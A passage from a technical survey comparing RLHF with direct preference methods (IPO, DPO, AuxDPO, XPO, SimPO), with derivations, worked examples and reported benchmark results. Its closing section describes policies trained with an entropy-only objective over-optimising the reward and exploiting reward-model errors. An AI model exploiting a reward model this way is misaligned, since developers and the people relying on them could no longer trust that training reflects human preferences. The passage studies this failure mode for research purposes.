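The reward model in RLHF has the same loss and, in principle, the same problem, because it predicts a certain win only when the reward gap is infinite. Gheshlaghi Azar and colleagues argue that in practice developers regularise the reward model, which keeps the gap finite. If the fitted gap is 3, the second stage multiplies the odds of the preferred response over the other by exp(3/β), so β still controls how far the policy moves from the reference policy. On their account, RLHF benefits from underfitting the preference data. DPO has no separate reward model to underfit, but stopping training early can serve the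 same purpose.

They then propose a loss with a finite optimum. They start from a general objective,

E[Ψ(P(y ≻ y′))] − β KL(π ‖ π_ref)

where y comes from the policy, y′ comes from a fixed rival policy μ, and Ψ is any non-decreasing function. If Ψ is the log-odds and the Bradley–Terry model holds, this objective has the same optimum as RLHF. But log-odds have no upper limit, and raising a win rate from 99% to 99.9% counts as much as raising it from 50% to 91%. Identity preference optimisation (IPO) sets Ψ(P) = P, so the policy maximises its plain win rate minus the penalty. The usual closed form applies, and *Human Alignment of Large Language Models through Online Preference Optimisation* (2024) states it as

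π*(y|x) ∝ π_ref(y|x) exp(P(y ≻ μ|x)/β)

A win rate lies between 0 and 1, so training can multiply the odds between two responses by at most exp(1/β), however one-sided the data is.

To fit this policy without a reward model, IPO regresses h on the recorded outcome. Each comparison appears in both orders, with a target of 1/β when the winner comes first and 0 when the loser does. Averaging the two squared errors gives

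½(h − 1/β)² + ½h² = (h − 1/(2β))² + constant

The loss for a unanimous pair is therefore lowest at h = 1/(2β), which is 5 at β = 0.1 and 0.5 at β = 1.

In the four-response example, the win rates against the uniform reference are 72.8% for AA, 28.3% for AB, 56.9% for BA and 42.0% for BB, counting a response against itself as a tie. At β = 1, the IPO optimum gives AA a probability of only 0.31, because win rates span a much narrower range than the rewards do. At β = 0.2, it gives AA, AB, BA and BB probabilities of 0.563, 0.061, 0.254 and 0.121, almost exactly the RLHF optimum at β = 1. When preferences are moderate, as they are here, changing the objective has little effect beyond what changing β would achieve.

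The objectives differ more on extreme preferences. A response that wins 1,000 comparisons for each loss has nearly the same win rate as one that wins a million, so IPO can't distinguish a bad mistake from a disastrous one. IPO's implicit reward is also a win rate against μ, as in Nash learning but with a fixed opponent, so it changes with μ. Both properties make IPO worse for inferring a stable reward behind labelers' choices, even if the resulting policy is safer.

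### How much data each route needs

*Reward Model Learning vs. Direct Policy Optimization* compares the routes when both classes are correct but the data are finite. The reward is a weighted sum of d_R features, the logarithm of the policy is a weighted sum of d_P features up to normalisation, and n is the number of comparisons. Leaving out constants, logarithms and terms for data coverage, the policy's expected reward falls short of the highest possible by

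- RLHF: β KL(π_opt ‖ π_ref) + √(d_R/n)
- DPO: β KL(π_opt ‖ π_ref) + d_P/(βn)

Here π_opt is the best policy without any penalty, so the first term is the loss caused by regularisation. An RLHF developer can shrink that term by lowering β, but a DPO developer can't lower β freely because doing so increases the other term. The best compromise is β ≈ √(d_P/n), which makes the DPO error about √(d_P/n).

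After that tuning, the bounds differ only in which dimension they contain. With 10 reward features, 1,000 policy features and 10,000 comparisons, they are about 0.03 for RLHF and 0.32 for DPO, and DPO would need 100 times as many comparisons to match RLHF's bound. The implication for language models is less clear, because developers usually build the reward model from the same network as the policy, so parameter counts give no reason to think d_R is smaller than the policy dimension.

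If β stays fixed, the DPO term shrinks like 1/n and the RLHF term only like 1/√n. *Reward Model Learning vs. Direct Policy Optimization* concludes that DPO seems to win once the dataset is large enough. A direct calculation makes this doubtful. If the fitted reward is off by e(y), and the second stage finds the exact optimum for it, the policy falls short of the best score on J(π) by about

Var(e)/(2β)

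where the variance is taken under π*. Errors in a fitted reward normally shrink like 1/√n, so their variance shrinks like 1/n, and RLHF gets the fast rate too. In the four-response example at β = 1, overrating AA by 0.2 costs 0.0048 and overrating it by 0.1 costs 0.0012, a quarter as much. The apparent advantage of DPO probably comes from a loose bound for RLHF at fixed β.

The paper also considers the case where the reward class can't represent the true reward, which gives RLHF an extra error that no amount of data removes. For DPO, the extra term is β KL(π_θ* ‖ π*), where π_θ* is the best policy in the class, and the paper proposes to control it by lowering β. This works if the divergence stays bounded. But if the class contains no good policy, the divergence grows roughly in proportion to 1/β, because β times the divergence is exactly how far π_θ* falls short of π* on the training objective.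 Suppose the only available policies give three responses probabilities in the ratio e^θ : e^−θ : 1, and the rewards are 0, 0 and 1. The best choice is θ = 0, which picks the third response a third of the time. As β goes to 0, the extra term approaches 2/3 instead of 0.

### When the policy class is too small

Gopalan, Ray Chowdhury and Banerjee (2025), in *Why DPO is a Misspecified Estimator and How to Fix It*, prove that a restricted policy class can make DPO lower the expected reward, even with unlimited comparisons from labelers who follow Bradley–Terry exactly.

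The argument is geometric. The rewards of all m possible responses form a point in m-dimensional space. A language model with d parameters can produce only a d-dimensional surface of implicit rewards, and the true reward usually lies off that surface. DPO picks the point on the surface whose predicted choices are closest to the labelers' real ones, measured by KL divergence and weighted by how often each pair appears in the data. Unless the true reward is on the surface, these weights determine which point DPO picks, even though they are unrelated to which policy is best.

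Their example has three responses with rewards 3, 2 and 1. The policy has one parameter, θ, and assigns the best, middle and worst responses probabilities in the ratio e^−θ : e^θ : 1. It can therefore favour the middle response over the worst only by making the best response less likely. The reference policy is uniform (θ = 0). The table gives the results for β = 1.

| Comparisons in the data | Best | Middle | Worst | Expected reward | Score J |
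|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None (reference policy) | 33% | 33% | 33% | 2.00 | 2.00 |
| Middle with worst only | 9% | 67% | 24% | 1.85 | 1.58 |
| Best with middle only | 51% | 19% | 31% | 2.20 | 2.12 |
| All pairs equally | 48% | 21% | 31% | 2.17 | 2.11 |
| RLHF with the true reward | 66% | 9% | 25% | 2.42 | 2.15 |

When nearly all the data compare the middle response with the worst, DPO fits those choices perfectly but scores below the untrained policy. This is worse than the falling likelihoods of preferred responses in ordinary DPO, because DPO now ranks the middle response above the best. RLHF with the right reward can't score below the reference here, since it can always keep θ = 0. The reference policy is uniform, so good coverage doesn't prevent DPO from failing this way.

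Gopalan and colleagues' remedy, AuxDPO, adds an adjustable number δ(y) to the implicit reward of each response. The δs absorb the part of the true reward that the policy can't express, subject to the constraint

E[δ(y) ∇log π_ref(y|x)] = 0

with y drawn from the reference. The constraint stops the δs from absorbing anything that RLHF's first step away from the reference would respond to. In the example, it forces the best and middle responses to have the same δ, so only θ can explain the gap between them. As long as the comparisons link all three responses, AuxDPO then finds θ = −0.5/β in whatever proportions the pairs appear.

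That is the RLHF answer only when β is large. At β = 1, AuxDPO picks the best response 51% of the time, compared with 66% for RLHF in the same class. The theory approximates the curved surface by its tangent at the reference policy, and changing a model noticeably means leaving the region where this approximation is accurate.

A second difficulty is that real networks have far more parameters than the dataset has responses, so the gradients of the training responses may be linearly independent. If so, only δ = 0 satisfies the constraint on the training data, and AuxDPO reduces to DPO. The tangent surface can then also fit any rewards on those responses, so misspecification appears only on responses outside the data. Gopalan and colleagues enforce the constraint through a penalty, which lets the δs stay nonzero, and some of the method's benefit may come from this.

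The benefit is large in their tests. They trained two versions of Llama 3.1 8B and measured each one's accuracy on MMLU-Pro, a set of multiple-choice questions in subjects such as law and chemistry. They trained one version on UltraFeedback, a general preference dataset, and the other on MMLU-Pro questions, with correct answers as the preferred responses.

| Method | Trained on UltraFeedback | Trained on MMLU-Pro |
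|---|---|---|
| No preference training | 25.4% | 25.4% |
| DPO | 27.1% | 46.6% |
| IPO | 31.7% | 47.2% |
| AuxDPO | 39.3% | 52.0% |

With the much smaller Qwen3-0.6B, training on UltraFeedback reduced ranking accuracy on the RewardBench 2 test by about 8% under both DPO and IPO, and raised it by 18% under AuxDPO. These comparisons include only direct methods, so they don't show whether AuxDPO performs as well as RLHF. It is also mildly surprising that IPO gained only 0.6 points when trained on MMLU-Pro. A correct answer always beats a wrong one in that data, so by the argument behind IPO, DPO should overfit most there.

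RLHF has the opposite weakness. If the policy class is rich but the reward class is too small, RLHF optimises the wrong reward, while DPO can still find the right policy. *Understanding the Performance Gap in Preference Learning* (2025) finds that the better route depends on which class is misspecified. A general claim that one route is better therefore needs an argument about real language models, and there are two main arguments of this kind.

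### Why explicit reward models generalise better

Explicit reward models usually cope better than implicit ones with paraphrases and translations. Razin and colleagues derive the reason from a single training step.

Suppose the network's representations are frozen and only its last layer learns. After a step on a preferred response y_w and a rejected response y_l, the explicit reward of some other response y changes in proportion to

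h(y) · (h(y_w) − h(y_l))

where h is the representation. The reward of y rises if its representation resembles the preferred response more than the rejected one. The words themselves don't enter. Since representations largely encode meaning, a paraphrase of a good answer gets a higher reward as well.

For an implicit reward, the change is a sum over pairs of tokens, one from y and one from a training response. Each term multiplies the similarity of the two preceding texts by a coefficient that depends on the tokens:

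ρ = 1[same token] − π(a|s′) − π(a′|s) + Σ_v π(v|s)π(v|s′)

Here a is the token of y that follows text s, and a′ is the training token that follows s′. Suppose the model gives "good" and "great" probability 1/2 each after both texts. If the preferred response contains "good", then ρ is 0.5 for another response with "good" and −0.5 for one with "great". Because the two probabilities must sum to 1, training on "good" lowers the reward of "great", even though a reward model should treat the words as near synonyms.

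Razin and colleagues prove an extreme version for one-token responses with frozen representations. On pairs of tokens absent from the training data, an implicit reward model stays at 50% accuracy however long it trains, while an explicit one can rank them correctly if the representations separate good tokens from bad ones.

They also tested this while training all parameters. They wrote four responses that agree with a statement and four that disagree, and trained models to prefer agreement. Both the explicit and implicit models were perfect on the original wording. On paraphrases, the explicit models were still perfect, but the implicit ones were correct only about 2% of the time, far below chance. Training had therefore taught the implicit models to prefer disagreement when the responses were reworded.

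On realistic data the differences were smaller but often still large. The table gives average accuracy across six language models.

| Training data | Test data | Explicit | Implicit |
|---|---|---|---|
| UltraFeedback (chat) | Held-out chat | 75.2% | 64.6% |
| | Paraphrased or translated chat | 66.5% | 60.2% |
| | Mathematics and code | 62.1% | 72.0% |
| RewardMATH | Held-out mathematics | 97.1% | 97.2% |
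| | Mathematics from another benchmark | 98.8% | 51.5% |
| | Chat and code | 50.5% | 51.7% |

Razin and colleagues count the other mathematics benchmark as a change of wording and the move from chat to mathematics as a change of subject. This is reasonable but partly a matter of judgement. Implicit models lead by ten points on mathematics and code, so sensitivity to tokens isn't always a handicap. Razin and colleagues don't settle why these models lead.

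Explicit models also give different responses more widely separated rewards. After rescaling for spread, the average reward gap on held-out chat was 1.01 for explicit models and 0.81 for implicit ones. Wider gaps help the second stage of RLHF, because a policy learns slowly when all its responses get similar rewards.

### Rewards that are simpler than policies

Swamy and colleagues base their explanation on the task, where recognising a good answer is often easier than producing one. In a maze, for example, a reward only has to check that a path reaches the exit without crossing a wall, while a policy has to give the right direction in every cell. If networks learn simple functions from fewer examples, the first stage of RLHF will find a simple reward quickly, and the second stage will search only the policies that are optimal for simple rewards. DPO searches all policies, including the many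 whose implied rewards are complicated.

The soft-Q view makes this argument more precise. A single softmax turns the soft Q-values that DPO learns into a policy, while computing soft Q-values from a reward takes much more computation. Learning Q-values from comparisons is therefore as hard as learning the policy, so interpreting the language model as a Q-function doesn't make DPO's task easier.

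To test the idea, Swamy and colleagues kept the two routes otherwise as similar as they could. They trained Pythia models to summarise Reddit posts, using DPO as the optimiser for both routes. The offline version trained directly on the human comparisons. For the online version, they trained a reward model on the same comparisons, sampled 25 summaries per prompt from the current policy, and ran DPO on the highest- and lowest-scoring ones. With GPT-4o as the judge, the online version did better. An online round also improved a model already trained with offline DPO, without any new human labels.

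Several rival explanations did poorly.

- More optimisation steps: offline DPO with a second pass over the data still trailed.
- More training prompts: nearly tripling the prompts for the online round barely changed the win rate.
- More varied data for the reward model: the online round still helped when all the comparisons came from a single policy.
- A better KL penalty: both versions used the same regulariser.

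Other results fit their hypothesis. A reward model much smaller than the policy was about as good at picking the best of several summaries as one the same size as the policy, which suggests that judging summaries is simpler than writing them. They also predicted that the online round would lose its advantage if judging were no simpler than writing. With two-word summaries, the online round added at most about one percentage point. With a reward based on ROUGE-L, which measures overlap with a particular human summary, it added nothing. Judging by that reward requires knowing the human summary, and anyone who knows it can copy it.

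The hypothesis implies that the gap should close with enough data, but it stayed at roughly 10 to 12 points when Swamy and colleagues varied the dataset size. They reply that summarisation may need far more comparisons than they had. That may be true, but then this experiment couldn't have counted against their hypothesis.

### Whether the two explanations agree

The two accounts address different outcomes. Razin and colleagues accept that the gap between judging responses and writing them may explain why RLHF produces better policies, but they deny that it explains why implicit reward models rank responses less accurately. They cite their test with Hamiltonian cycles, which the implicit model could recognise but not generate.

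Swamy and colleagues do apply their hypothesis to rankings, though. In their tests, explicit reward models ranked held-out summaries most accurately, followed by implicit models without a reference policy, and then DPO's implicit rewards. They attribute this to the implicit models having to learn something more complex. The Hamiltonian-cycle result is strong evidence against that as a general rule, because few tasks have a wider gap in difficulty between judging a solution and producing one. Implicit models also do better on mathematics and code, which counts against it too.

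The accounts also differ on short responses. Sensitivity to tokens should hurt DPO even when a response is one token long, as in Razin and colleagues' theorem, whereas the advantage of simple rewards should vanish. The online route's advantage almost vanished with two-word summaries, which favours Swamy and colleagues' account. But the most likely two-word summaries probably reuse words from the training data, and the theorem concerns unseen words, so a test with new vocabulary would be more decisive. The ROUGE-L experiment can't distinguish the accounts, because a reward for matching particular words is the kind that a token-sensitive model should learn well.

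The findings also differ, to a lesser extent, on the role of the reference policy. Swamy and colleagues found that including it lowered ranking accuracy, while Razin and colleagues found that removing it didn't close the gap with explicit reward models. Both can be right if the reference policy accounts for a small part of the gap.

Most plausibly, token sensitivity explains much of the difference in ranking, and the simplicity of rewards contributes separately to the difference between policies. In both cases, the equivalence theorem fails to hold in practice because gradient descent on a finite dataset reaches different functions in the reward and policy classes, even if the two classes contain the same functions. If we interpret RLHF as inverse reinforcement learning, two fits to the same labelers' choices can therefore describe those labelers differently on new text, even though both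 are consistent with the data.

### Responses outside the data

Missing coverage affects the two routes differently. If labelers in the four-response example compare only AA with BA, DPO's loss is the same for the true optimum and for a policy that answers AA 0.9% of the time, BA 0.4%, BB 0.1% and AB 98.6%. In RLHF, a reward model whose outputs span a range of R can't change any odds by more than a factor of exp(R/β), so the KL penalty still limits the damage. Swamy and colleagues credit a proof along these lines to Song and co-workers and accept that it explains part of the gap between the routes.

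Collecting new comparisons is the direct solution, and the question is then which responses to show labelers. The method of Xie and colleagues, exploratory preference optimisation (XPO), answers it with the implicit soft values. In each round, labelers compare a response from the current policy with one from the reference. The next policy then minimises the DPO loss on all comparisons so far, plus

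α Σ log π(y|x)

where the sum runs over the responses drawn from the reference and α is a small positive weight.

XPO deliberately makes reference responses less probable because this raises V(x), the score the policy is expected to reach. By the telescoping sum, a response's scaled log-ratio is its implied reward minus V(x). If the undetermined constant in the reward is set so that reference responses earn zero on average, V(x) is −β times their average log-ratio. Among policies that fit the comparisons about equally well, XPO therefore favors the most optimistic one.

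In the example, the bonus favours the policy that nearly always answers AB over the true optimum. The average log-probability of the four responses is −4.29 under that policy and −1.70 under the optimum. The model then produces AB, labelers reject it, and the next round rules that policy out. If AB had been an excellent answer that the reference rarely gave, the same bonus would have led the model to it. Ordinary DPO on fresh samples can miss such an answer indefinitely, because nothing in its objective encourages the model to try it.

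Xie and colleagues' guarantee for XPO assumes that the policy class contains the optimum, which isn't true in Gopalan and colleagues' example, but it doesn't require a reference policy with good coverage. XPO also relies on people to judge each round of deliberately unusual responses, so it gains new information about labelers. The online training in Swamy and colleagues' experiments reused a fixed reward model, so it only made better use of the information labelers had already provided.

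### Training towards the optimum

Even with a correct reward, the second stage of RLHF still has to find the optimal policy. Developers have usually used PPO for this, which is derived without soft Q-values. The 2025 paper *KL-Regularised Q-Learning* starts from soft Q-values and arrives at nearly the same algorithm.

The language model and a second network for state values V together define a Q-value:

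Q(s,a) = V(s) + β log(π(a|s)/π_ref(a|s))

This choice satisfies one of the two soft Bellman equations automatically, because the policy's probabilities sum to 1. Training only has to enforce the other, by moving Q(s,a) towards an estimate G of r(s,a) + V(s′). The gradient of the squared error ½(Q − G)² with respect to the policy's parameters is

−β (G − β log(π(a|s)/π_ref(a|s)) − V(s)) ∇log π(a|s)

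The bracket is the estimated return, net of the KL penalty, minus the second network's predicted value. PPO multiplies ∇log π by the same kind of quantity at the start of each update, before its limits on the size of a policy change take effect. A regression step on Q-values and a policy improvement step therefore point in the same direction. The paper proves an equivalence, in a specific sense, with a version of PPO, which helps explain why PPO approximately solves for the soft-Q optimum.

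On summarisation and single-turn dialogue, the new method matched PPO at maximising the RLHF objective and won more often when a language model judged the outputs. Because the two methods scored equally on the objective, the judge's choices must depend on something the objective leaves out. The higher win rate is therefore a reason to use the new method, but it isn't evidence that the method gets closer to the optimum.

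Both methods keep the reference model. *Failure Modes of Maximum Entropy RLHF*, also from 2025, examines what happens without it. It shows that SimPO, an offline method that scores a response by its average log-probability per token and uses no reference model, can be derived from reinforcement learning with an entropy bonus. SimPO does well on fixed datasets, but in the paper's online experiments, policies trained with the entropy objective over-optimised the reward, and their divergence from the starting model was unstable even at very low learning rates. KL-penalised training stayed stable in the same setting.

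The closed form suggests why. With only an entropy bonus, the optimal policy is proportional to exp(r/β), so token strings differ in probability only through their reward. Suppose one sensible response has a reward of 5, and 10^500 meaningless ones have a reward of 0. To give the sensible response 99% of the probability, β has to be about 0.004. A spurious reward advantage of 0.1 then multiplies a response's odds by about 10^10, so the policy can exploit errors in the reward model with almost no restraint. A reference policy that already makes the meaningless strings rare lets the developer use a much larger β. Offline training may avoid the problem because the comparisons contain mostly fluent text and the policy never trains on its own stranger outputs.
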